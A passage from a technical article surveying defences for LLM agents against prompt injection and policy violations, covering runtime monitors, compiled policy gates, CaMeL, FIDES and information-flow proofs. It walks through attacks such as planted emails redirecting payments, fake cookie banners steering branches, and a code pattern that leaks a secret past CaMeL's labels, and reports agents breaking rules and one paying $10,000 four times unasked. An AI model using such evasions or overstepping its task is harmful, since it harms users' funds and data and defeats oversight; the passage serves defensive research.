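Another experiment tested a failure that a single-run monitor can catch. An agent driven by Qwen3-30B, a small open model, worked on a calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the agreed limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 of 60, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a guard that counted cumulative disclosure, it never exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked none of the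 120 harmless runs.

This is good evidence for giving a monitor memory, but it is not relevant to the proof, because a limit on total disclosure is a safety property. The failure also depended on the model, since a second agent, running Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

It is less clear whether capable agents break the relational rule in practice. Pandey and colleagues found no leak in 80 scheduling trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which they kept the free and busy slots the same and changed only the hidden reason. An early analysis had reported a leak, but its program was counting a word that happened to vary between the messages, while the slots offered were identical. Whether a test finds a leak therefore depends on α, the choice of details that count as a disclosure.

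With no leaks in *n* trials, the largest leak rate *p* that remains plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 80 trials, *p* is about 3.7%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a leak, and the result would apply only to situations like those tested. Sonnet 4.6 also refused an injected instruction to forward data in all ten trials and stayed within the limits of a narrow consent in ten others, but with ten trials of each, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

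Pandey and colleagues point out that the model's own behaviour, not a monitor, kept the information safe in these trials, so an organisation that replaces the model has to test again. Most of their evidence is similarly limited because it comes from synthetic tasks and only a few live agents. They name realistic work with many tools as the next step. The proof does not depend on these experiments, but it cannot show how often an agent's choices reveal something that matters.

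### The remaining choices

Pandey and colleagues see three ways for an organisation that needs the purpose rule to detect violations: accept false alarms, audit the agent offline, or compare runs while the agent works. The organisation can also prevent violations by keeping the unauthorised information away from whatever decides the disclosure.

A monitor that accepts false alarms enforces a stricter rule that a single run can break, such as "send nothing outside after reading confidential data". Fred Schneider noted that monitors which claim to stop information flow enforce such a rule, and that it also forbids harmless runs. Strict rules can rule out most combinations of policies. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues combined the policies of a session's tools so that the strictest one governed them all. With 16 policies covering 32 tools, their default mode rejected 79.2% of pairs of policies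 and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode, in which tools without clearance may handle sensitive data as long as it stays inside the organisation, rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples.

These are shares of all possible combinations, including many that no user would ever need, so they don't measure how much real work would stop. But if the payment agent may not send anything after reading a confidential balance, it can never check the balance and then pay, because a transfer is a message to an outsider.

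An offline audit tests the agent without interrupting its work. The auditor runs the agent many times on pairs of situations that differ only in the unauthorised detail, as in the trials with Sonnet 4.6, and compares the disclosures. For the payment agent, the auditor would keep the invoices the same, change the balance and compare the payment dates. This can reveal a consistent pattern before suppliers notice it, but it cannot stop a particular payment. An injected instruction that arrives after the audit may also make the agent's disclosures depend on unauthorised details in a way the auditor never saw.

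Comparing runs during operation could stop the payment. Clarkson and Schneider proved that if some fixed number *k* of runs is always enough to show that a rule has been broken, the rule is a safety property of *k* copies of the system running side by side. For the purpose rule, *k* is two. Before the agent pays, the harness could run a second copy with a different balance and hold the payment if the dates differ. The second copy needs simulated tools so that it doesn't move any money. The extra run also adds cost and delay. Code can compare two payment dates reliably, but comparing free text might require a model, and Llama 4 Maverick missed almost half of the violations in that role. Some differences between runs will also be due to chance. None of the six defences that Pandey and colleagues examined compares runs in this way.

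Such a comparison must also be defined carefully. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares pairs of an agent's runs with pairs from a reference agent to check whether the agent leaks anything that the reference would not. Suppose the reference tells a caller whether one guess at a secret code is right, and an injection makes the real agent send the whole code. For any two different codes, some guess would get different answers from the reference. If the definition allows a new guess for each pair of codes, the injected agent passes, even though the reference reveals only one bit in each run. Fixing the guess before the codes are chosen exposes the leak, because the reference gives the same answer for any two codes other than the guess, while the injected agent's outputs still differ.

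Withholding the information makes detection unnecessary. The component that writes the disclosure receives only what the purpose authorises, so its choices cannot depend on anything else. For the payment agent, code in the harness would read the balance and pass only whether it covers the invoice to the component that picks the date. Pandey and colleagues compare this to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each level of secrecy. Withholding requires an extra run, and the agent can no longer use the withheld information for legitimate ends, such as keeping cash in the account when money is short.

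A company can also remove the agent's freedom to choose when to pay. If the policy requires the agent to pay every invoice on its due date, or to ask the user when the account balance is too low, the balance can affect the payment date only when it doesn't cover the invoice. A monitor can then check the date in a single run. The company would lose any discount for paying early.

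## Turning a written policy into rules a machine can check

A due date is easy to check because a payment either matches it or does not. Most company policies are less exact. Suppose the company handbook contains this rule: "Pay only approved invoices, and only to known suppliers." An employee would probably follow it easily, but a monitor cannot apply it until someone has decided what words like "approved" and "known" mean and where the monitor can look up the facts.

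### One sentence worked by hand

The sentence has to become at least four predicates, conditions that are each true or false for a given payment.

| Predicate | Data it reads | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The payment is for this invoice | The proposed call and the invoice record | Whether the amount must match exactly |
| The invoice is approved | The approval entry in the accounting system | Who may approve, and whether a later change to the invoice cancels the approval |
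| The supplier is known | The supplier register | Who may add a supplier, and how old an entry must be before it counts |
| The account belongs to the supplier | The supplier register | Who confirms new bank details, and how |

The handbook mentions only the second and third. Without the first, the agent could use one approved invoice to justify any number of payments. Without the fourth, it could pay a thief who uses a known supplier's name.

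How a rule defines "known" affects both false alarms and detection. Kekatos and colleagues' lookup rule treats anyone in the transaction history as known. Compared with a rule that flags every transfer, it reduced alarms on the harmless GPT-4o runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across 700 harmless banking runs by several models, it removed 75 alarms and added none.

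Even "pay" needs a decision, because scheduling a transfer and changing a scheduled one are separate tools. If the rule names only `send_money`, an attacker can use the others. After these decisions, the rule might read as follows. The harness executes a call that sends, schedules or changes a payment only if:

- the call names an invoice in the accounting system;
- an authorised approver, other than the person who entered the invoice, has approved its current version;
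- the supplier has been in the register for at least 30 days;
- the payee's account is the one in the register;
- the amount equals what is still unpaid on the invoice.

The last condition blocks both a second payment and the three instalments of €4,000 that avoided the need for a second signature. A company that often uses new suppliers might prefer a phone call to the 30-day wait. The rule also requires adding an invoice number field to AgentDojo's `send_money` tool, which doesn't have one. The model would fill in this field, but it could not make an unapproved invoice count as approved, because the harness reads the approval from the accounting system.

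### Which clauses code can check

Clauses differ in what a check has to know.

| What the check needs | Payment policy | Airline policy |
|---|---|---|
| The call and current records | Pay only the account in the register | Book at most five passengers per reservation |
| Earlier events in the run | Get the user's confirmation before paying | Get the user's confirmation before changing a booking |
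| A judgement of meaning | Query any invoice that looks unusual | Offer no compensation unless the user explicitly asks |

Whether a rule belongs in the first or second group depends on the company's records. The unpaid amount on an invoice reflects earlier payments, but if the accounting system keeps it up to date, the harness can check it from a single call. One clause can also need all three kinds of check. A rule in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) says that aircraft with a protective medical marking may carry only medical cargo. To check it, a monitor has to track where the aircraft is and when it received the marking, and interpret the free-text part of the cargo manifest.

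An organisation can sometimes rewrite a clause that needs judgement as a rule that code can enforce. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) suggests blocking the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation", though this would also refuse a customer who asks for "some money back". The payment agent's owner could similarly replace "looks unusual" with "is more than twice the supplier's last invoice", but that would miss smaller frauds.

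Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Forty-nine gave the agent no security or safety rules, and 19 gave only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining unsafe. Seven gave requirements specific enough to verify, and five were unclear. A high score on most of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an agent would follow a particular company's policy.

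The researchers then examined the policies of two benchmarks that do state rules, τ²-Bench for customer service and CAR-bench for in-car assistants. They added a third policy for medical records, which language models had largely written. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Of these, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking a call's arguments or showing a fixed confirmation dialogue. Without the medical policy, the share rises to 59 of 69, or about 86%. The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, and common sense.

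When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. On the airline tasks, the rate was 52% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-5. With the checks on, the rate was necessarily zero because the same code blocked violations and counted them. Agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without, and significantly more on CAR-bench. Hong and colleagues think the refusal messages helped because the agent could use them to see what was wrong and try something else.

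### From policy document to gate

Writing such checks by hand takes time, and somebody has to update them when the policy changes. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that does most of the translation automatically.

1. A program splits the written policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause and repeats this five times. For each rule it picks a condition from a fixed list, which people wrote for the domain, and names the tools to guard.
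3. Ordinary code checks the proposed rules against the tools' definitions, without running the agent. It repairs or rejects rules that cannot work, then discards those that too few of the five attempts produced. This is static verification.
4. The compiler saves the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.
5. While the agent works, a gate checks every proposed tool call against the rules. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. When it refuses a call, it tells the agent which rule applied.

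Static verification was essential. A shop's policy required authenticating the customer at the start of the conversation, but the model's proposed rule blocked every tool until then, including the two that perform authentication, so no customer could have been served. Other proposed rules required confirmation just to look up a flight, or depended on an argument the tool does not have. Such faults affected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail ones. After merging duplicates, the compiler kept 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate test with every check switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

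A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. One telecoms policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded runs of an agent that had no gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

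They tested the gate on τ²-Bench with a small open model, gemma-4-26B. They counted violations with a separate set of rules written by hand, because using the gate's own rules would have been circular.

| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed calls that change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations among them | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
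| Violations if one "yes" covers several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Calls refused | – | 226 | – | 208 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The violation rate fell 26-fold for the airline and 4.5-fold for the shop. The third row shows the effect of reading one ambiguous phrase differently. Both policies require "explicit user confirmation" before a change, and the hand-written rules require a new confirmation for each change. If a single "yes" may cover several announced changes, the reductions are 14-fold for the airline and 2.6-fold for the shop.

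Neither change in the share of tasks completed is statistically significant, but the share of airline tasks that the agent completed in all three attempts rose significantly, from 23.0% to 37.0%. An improper cancellation leaves the airline's database in the wrong state, which counts as a failed task, so preventing it can turn a failure into a success. Most refusals in both domains were for missing confirmation.

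Enforcing the rules can reduce task completion much more when the agent has to act on things it has read. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own. Their banking policy allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. The compiled rules reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In the workplace chat tasks, completion fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Users in those tasks often ask the agent to open a link or write to a channel that it has to find in a message, and the rules block any target the user has not named.

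The banking result also shows the effect of requiring "approved invoices". In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the gate allowed a payment that the attacker had requested, but to a payee already in the transaction history. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. In one of them, the user had only asked a question, and the agent sent $10,000 to a known payee four times. The benchmark counts none of these as successful attacks because the money did not reach the attacker. The hand-worked rule would have refused these payments because they had no approved invoice.

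Yu and colleagues have published their rules but not the compiler or the gate, so others cannot repeat the whole experiment. A stronger model would probably break fewer rules without a gate, as GPT-5 did in Hong and colleagues' test, so the gate would have fewer violations to prevent.

### Verified code and weighted rules

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the policy as a program, along with a contract for it. The system first asks the user about ambiguities, such as who may approve an invoice. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading itself. It then tests the program and passes it to Nagini, a tool that proves properties of Python code. Nagini tries to establish

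{*C*_pre} *p* {*C*_post}

This means that if the conditions *C*_pre hold before the program *p* runs, the conditions *C*_post hold afterwards. For the payment agent, *C*_post might be that *p* returns "allow" only if the invoice is approved and the supplier is known. If the proof fails, the model revises the program or the contract and the system tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

This is stronger than NOMOS's static verification, which checks only for particular defects. But a model also writes the contract, so the proof shows only that two translations of the policy agree, and both could be wrong in the same way. In the published experiments, a language model fills in the program's inputs at run time. If an email causes that model to mark an unknown supplier as known, the verified program follows its rules and allows the payment. Reading the input from the supplier register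 with ordinary code would remove this weakness.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract individual policies from long documents such as regulations and company handbooks, turn them into logical rules, split vague rules into more concrete ones and merge duplicates. Human experts may then correct the result. Because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, the system gives each one a weight and allows an action if the weighted rules make it look safe enough. This prevents one bad rule from blocking all work, but it also lets other rules outweigh a correct one, which a company would not want for a rule about "known suppliers".

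Chen and colleagues report that *ShieldAgent* identified 90.1% of rule violations in its tests, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%. The first figure measures how many of the violated rules the system catches when it examines an agent's actions. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, cite it as "rule recall", which a reader could mistake for the share of a document's rules that the system extracts.

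If the payment agent broke a rule twice a week, a system with that recall would miss about ten violations a year, assuming no attacker was looking for the kinds it misses. If translation instead lost a tenth of the rules, say two of twenty clauses, the gate would miss every violation of those two. If one of them were the clause about known suppliers, the other eighteen might not stop a payment to a thief.

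### How a translation can fail

If the translation leaves out a clause or a tool, the omission is hard to notice because the gate never refuses anything under the missing rule and the agent appears to work well. In the retail test, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. Yu and colleagues could count these violations only because their hand-written set included both clauses.

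Inconsistent rules set conditions that cannot all be true, or block the step that would satisfy them. Users notice this quickly because legitimate work stops and they cannot restart it. NOMOS finds many such faults, but it checks for deadlocks one rule at a time. Two rules can each pass this check and still deadlock if each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other.

An unfaithful rule runs but means something different from the policy it came from. The airline's policy bars changes to basic economy flights, but another clause lets those passengers change cabin. The compiled rule blocked cabin changes too. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The mistake was discovered when the refusals conflicted with the output of a language model that had the full policy. That output can't settle such conflicts on its own, since the model was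 wrong in 30 of 77 disagreements in a related check.

A proof can show that the compiled rules are consistent and that every payment tool has at least one rule, because both properties depend only on the rules and the tools. But it cannot show that the rules include every clause of the handbook or preserve each clause's meaning, because the handbook is ordinary prose and has no formal meaning to compare them with. If the company writes a formal contract first, it can prove that the rules match the contract, but somebody still has to compare the contract with the handbook.

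*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck in making agents verifiably safe. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. This shows that a translation can be valid in the formal language and still mean the wrong thing. The percentages don't estimate how often a translated payment policy would be wrong, because planning problems differ from payment rules and the survey gives most of its main findings the lowest grade for certainty.

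The company can use example payments to look for rules that are missing or misstate the policy. Someone who knows the policy but has not seen the rules lists payments that the policy should allow or forbid, including awkward cases such as a known supplier with a new account or an invoice that changed after approval. The gate then decides each case, and a person checks the handbook wherever the gate's decision differs from the expected one. Sometimes the handbook is unclear, and the finance director has to settle what it means before anyone can correct the rule.

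## Separating the plan from untrusted data

A correct payment rule is of little use unless the harness can trace where the payee's account number came from. In an ordinary agent, one model reads the email and writes the transfer, so any sentence in the context may have influenced any argument of the call. A monitor can only search earlier results for the number or treat every argument as untrusted. Several research systems avoid this problem by splitting the agent. One model plans without seeing untrusted text, another reads that text but cannot act, and ordinary code passes values between them and records where each one came from.

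### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant with three parts:

- The privileged model takes instructions from the user and can request tool calls.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The designer should expect it to "go rogue at any moment".
- The controller is ordinary software that executes the calls and stores the results in variables.

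Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller fetches the email, stores it as `$VAR1`, and passes only the variable's name to the privileged model. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2` and shows it to the user. The privileged model never reads the email or the summary.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can pass on its answer after checking that it is on the list. Free text has to stay in a variable, no matter how many models have processed it.

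Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also trick the user into copying that text into the privileged model by hand.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw, which is that the attacker cannot change which steps the agent takes but can change the values used in them. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model extracts the account number from the email. An instruction planted in the email can make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number instead, which the controller then passes to `send_money`.

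### CaMeL

The same researchers, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, designed CaMeL to fix this flaw and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its parts:

- The planner is a model that sees the user's request but no tool results. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python.
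- The quarantined model has no tools. The program calls it like a function, and it returns data in a specified format, such as an email address.
- The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It also keeps track of which values each new value was computed from.
- Each value has labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities. They record its sources and who may read it.
- A policy is a Python function that the interpreter runs before a tool call. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

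For the payment task, the planner might write this:

```python
email = read_inbox()
invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the supplier's account number and the amount due",
    email, output_schema=Invoice)
send_money(recipient=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

If the inbox holds the planted message, the run goes as follows:

1. The interpreter stores the message in `email` and labels it as coming from an outside sender. The planner has already finished and never sees it.
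2. The quarantined model obeys the message and returns the attacker's account number. The number is in a valid format, so the format check does not catch it.
3. The interpreter gives `invoice.account` the outside label, because it was computed from `email`.
4. Before `send_money`, the policy finds that the recipient came from an outside sender. It refuses the call or asks the user.

A genuine invoice gets the same label, so this policy would block legitimate payments too. It needs an exception for accounts in the supplier register, regardless of who mentioned them. The amount also came from the email, so the policy could check it against the approved invoice in the accounting system.

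The reader labels help prevent an attacker from extracting data through the transfer's reference field. If a plan puts the account balance in that field, the policy can detect that the supplier is not one of the balance's permitted readers.

Because the planner receives no emails or bank records, a company could use a cloud model for planning and run a smaller quarantined model on its own machines.

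### FIDES and the rule for combining labels

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, asks its planner for one action at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label (*i*, *R*). The integrity *i* is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and *R* is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

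(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

Here T ⊔ T = T, and every other combination of integrity labels gives U, so the result is trusted only if both inputs are. Only people who may read both inputs may read the result.

Suppose the payment agent writes a note that uses an invoice email and the company's bank balance. The email is labelled (U, {user, supplier}) and the balance (T, {user, accountant}). The note gets the label (U, {user}), so the agent may show it to the user but not send it to the supplier or the accountant.

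Before a tool call, FIDES can check two rules. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the decision to make the call and all the call's arguments must be trusted. For a call that sends data out, everyone who can read the channel must be allowed to read the data. The second rule limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it, because even an agent that follows injected instructions cannot send data to someone who is not allowed to read it.

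With simple label tracking, everything the model writes after an untrusted email enters the context is also untrusted, so the first rule blocks every payment. FIDES therefore hides a result in a variable if adding it to the context would make the context less trusted or restrict who may read it. In a list of transactions, the planner might see the amounts and dates but not the subject lines. The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool, have an isolated model process it, or read it, in which case the context takes on the value's label.

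Costa and colleagues also allow an exception for values with few possibilities. Their labels can include a data type, and a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no because it carries only one bit. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a short list of options leaves little room for a planted instruction. But the number of bits doesn't limit the damage, since a wrong yes to paying a €12,000 invoice still costs €12,000.

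### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, without the exception for small values. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, as reported in the September 2025 version of their paper.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
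| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded, but no attack succeeded against either agent once checks were on. The security therefore came from the checks, and hiding values recovered some of the tasks that the checks had prevented. On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks, and about 16 points more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES, but the researchers rejected all three after reading the runs. The kinds of attack they discounted included those that only changed the text the agent produced, although a false summary can still mislead a user.

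Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 using MiMo-v2.5, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, it completed 18 of 48 with each model, and none of 588 attacks succeeded. The 95% confidence intervals are about 27 points either way, but in a separate test by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 6 of the 16 banking tasks, the same share as 18 of 48. It completed 49 of 97 tasks across all four groups.

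Planning before reading untrusted data stops many attacks without any labels. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks, the attack needs a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain. A plan to summarize recent transactions, for instance, never calls `send_money`. Only the other 47 pairs really test the policies, so a score over all 144 makes the policies look more effective than they are.

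FIDES uses more tokens than CaMeL because it calls its planner at every step. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. A CaMeL design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and a FIDES design used 29.6 times as many. The difference is probably smaller on AgentDojo, where plans contain about five tool calls.

### What researchers have proved

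Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two states of the data that tools can use, and let *d*₁ =_L *d*₂ mean that their public parts are equal. Let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls in a run. Explicit secrecy requires that

*d*₁ =_L *d*₂ ⇒ *g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂)

The property requires that the same calls have the same public effects whatever the secret data are. It does not cover whether different secrets would have led the agent to make different calls. The proof also assumes that the model is deterministic and does not account for timing.

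CaMeL fixes the possible sequences of calls before the agent reads any untrusted data. Foerster and colleagues call this property control flow integrity, and it follows from the design if the interpreter works correctly. CaMeL has no comparable theorem about its labels, and its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

Garby and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value and conversation has a label, and a program can start a separate conversation to isolate untrusted text. Designers can therefore build a dual-LLM agent or another design in the language, and the theorem applies to all such agents, including those that write and run their own code.

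The theorem is a form of noninterference. It compares two inputs that look the same to an observer with limited access. Let μ and ν be the probability distributions of what the observer sees in the two cases, and let div be the probability that the program does not finish, for instance because a failed check halts it. Then

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

where Δ measures the difference between the distributions and is 0 if they are identical. If the program always finishes, the observer learns nothing about the hidden input. If it fails to finish 10% of the time in both cases, the difference is at most 0.1. For the payment agent, the two inputs could be inboxes that differ only in a stranger's email. If every run finishes, the trusted outputs then have the same distribution for both inboxes.

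Useful agents need exceptions, so LLMbda has an `endorse` command that marks an untrusted value as trusted. Reviewers can find each use of it in the program, whereas under a FIDES policy that accepts small values, they cannot tell a harmless answer from a leak. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing a value cannot weaken the protection of secrets. They checked the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, and the interpreter they verified is the same program that calls the model.

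Their test agent, Randori, first tries its plan on artificial data. Errors from these trials therefore contain nothing from an attacker, and the planner can safely use them to revise the plan. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies on. Randori had an advantage in this comparison because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its planner can endorse values. Without endorsement, completion fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. The theorem does not cover whether an endorsement was wise, and Garby and colleagues concede that nothing stops a planner from endorsing too freely.

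### Information carried by branching

A payment agent that reveals a high balance by paying early still satisfies explicit secrecy, because the balance affects only which calls it makes. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because, they argue, full noninterference would in practice forbid any call with public effects after a call that may read secrets.

CaMeL tracks some of this information. If a plan sends an email only when the balance exceeds a limit, the interpreter applies the balance's label to the call inside the branch, and the policy refuses it. But Garby and colleagues found a way around this, based on a problem that programming researchers have known about since the 1970s:

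```python
flag = True
signal = True
if balance > limit:
    flag = False
if flag:
    signal = False
if signal:
    send_money(supplier, 0.01)
```

When the balance is high, the program sets `flag` to false and skips the second branch. `signal` stays true and keeps its public label, because CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it. The transfer goes through, and the supplier learns from it that the balance is high.

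LLMbda halts a program that tries to change public state inside a branch that depends on a secret, but the halt itself can reveal about one bit of the secret. CaMeL can leak more because the loop that retries failed plans runs outside its interpreter. An attacker who can steer the retries can learn one bit from each and eventually recover the whole secret.

The planner would have to write such a program, and it has not read the attacker's email. The weakness matters most if the planner is compromised or the user pastes hostile text into the request. A planner could also write a revealing branch by accident, as in the early-payment example.

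### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data contain. "Send my three latest emails to Anna" is data independent because the agent can send the emails without reading them. An agent told to "deal with the invoices in my inbox" has to read an invoice before it can decide whether to pay, query or forward it, so that task is not data independent. By their count, the next step depends on the data in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and about 43% of its banking and chat tasks.

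Many of FIDES's failures on banking tasks were therefore intended. One task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions to schedule a payment, but reading the file makes the context untrusted. Under the exception for small values, an isolated model could read an invoice and choose an action from a fixed list such as pay, query or forward, and the planner could then continue without reading the invoice itself.

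A planner can also defeat the separation by writing a plan that lets untrusted data choose which tools run. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. To carry out that request, the planner in two of Garby and colleagues' runs of CaMeL without policies wrote a loop with a command for each tool. The attacker could then control the agent through the file's contents, even though the planner never saw them.

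Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem to need even more feedback, since they look at the screen before each click. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a branch for every situation it could predict, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. During the run, a quarantined model answered questions about the screen, and the answers selected the branch. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

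Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 tasks on its own. Under this design, it solved 28% of them at the first attempt and 57% within five attempts, though the higher figure assumes that somebody can pick out the successful attempt. An agent can therefore plan ahead when working on a screen, but it still completes far fewer tasks than it would without this design.

### False data inside a permitted step

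The attacker can still mislead the quarantined model. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner, and the plan's step for closing banners clicked on it. They call this branch steering, because the attacker selects among branches that the planner wrote. CaMeL's policies offer little help, because a click on given coordinates has no fixed meaning. Neither checking the page's code nor asking a second model stopped all the attacks without causing many false alarms.

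Labels work better with a tool such as `send_money`, but they record where a value came from, not whether it is true. Of 1,296 attacks on Randori, two succeeded, both on the same banking task. The user asked the agent to pay a bill using the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Because the planner had endorsed the contents, the policy allowed the payment. Garby and colleagues note that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind, and that CaMeL's threat model excludes it. The agent would need a source other than the file to confirm that the bill is genuine.

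### Checking a plan before it runs

A written plan has the advantage that a program can examine it before the agent makes any call. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT adds this step to CaMeL. It turns the plan into a model with finitely many states and marks values as tainted if they come from untrusted tools or the quarantined model. A model checker then looks for any path that breaks a rule. One of their rules is

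AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path". The payment plan above breaks this rule, so CaMeLoT would reject it before the agent opened the inbox. It would then return the path that breaks the rule to the planner for repair. A repaired plan could take the payee and amount from the company's records, as long as no untrusted value selects the record.

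Rules can also require something to happen. An operator could require that every path through a plan either pays the invoice or reports the problem to the user. A monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce this rule. But the check covers only the plan, and the bank may still reject the transfer.

CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in advance. The other six depend on facts that emerge during the run, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to run its own checks. In a scenario about security incidents, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL was not built to express, so the test shows what kinds of rules CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how often they matter.

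### Comparison with an agent that never obeys outsiders

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also exists in the reference agent. An assistant that sends its user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting can therefore count as relatively secure, even though it violates strict noninterference.

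The paper's main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that withdraws tools. Every plan is relatively secure if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call, that the times at which the model follows injections are fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

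The paper also uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove or refute relative security for 25 small example agents. In one example, the user approves the agent's next message, and an injected call uses the approval to send private data instead. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data match the approved text. For the payment agent, an approval should therefore cover the reference text as well as the payee and amount.

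This definition covers only leaks. A transfer to a thief may reveal nothing about the user's data, so a relatively secure agent could still make one. A fence that withdraws `send_money` would prevent the transfer, but then the agent could not make any payments after reading its mail. That loss does not count against the agent under the definition, because the reference agent has the same fence.

### Rebuilding dependencies from the trace

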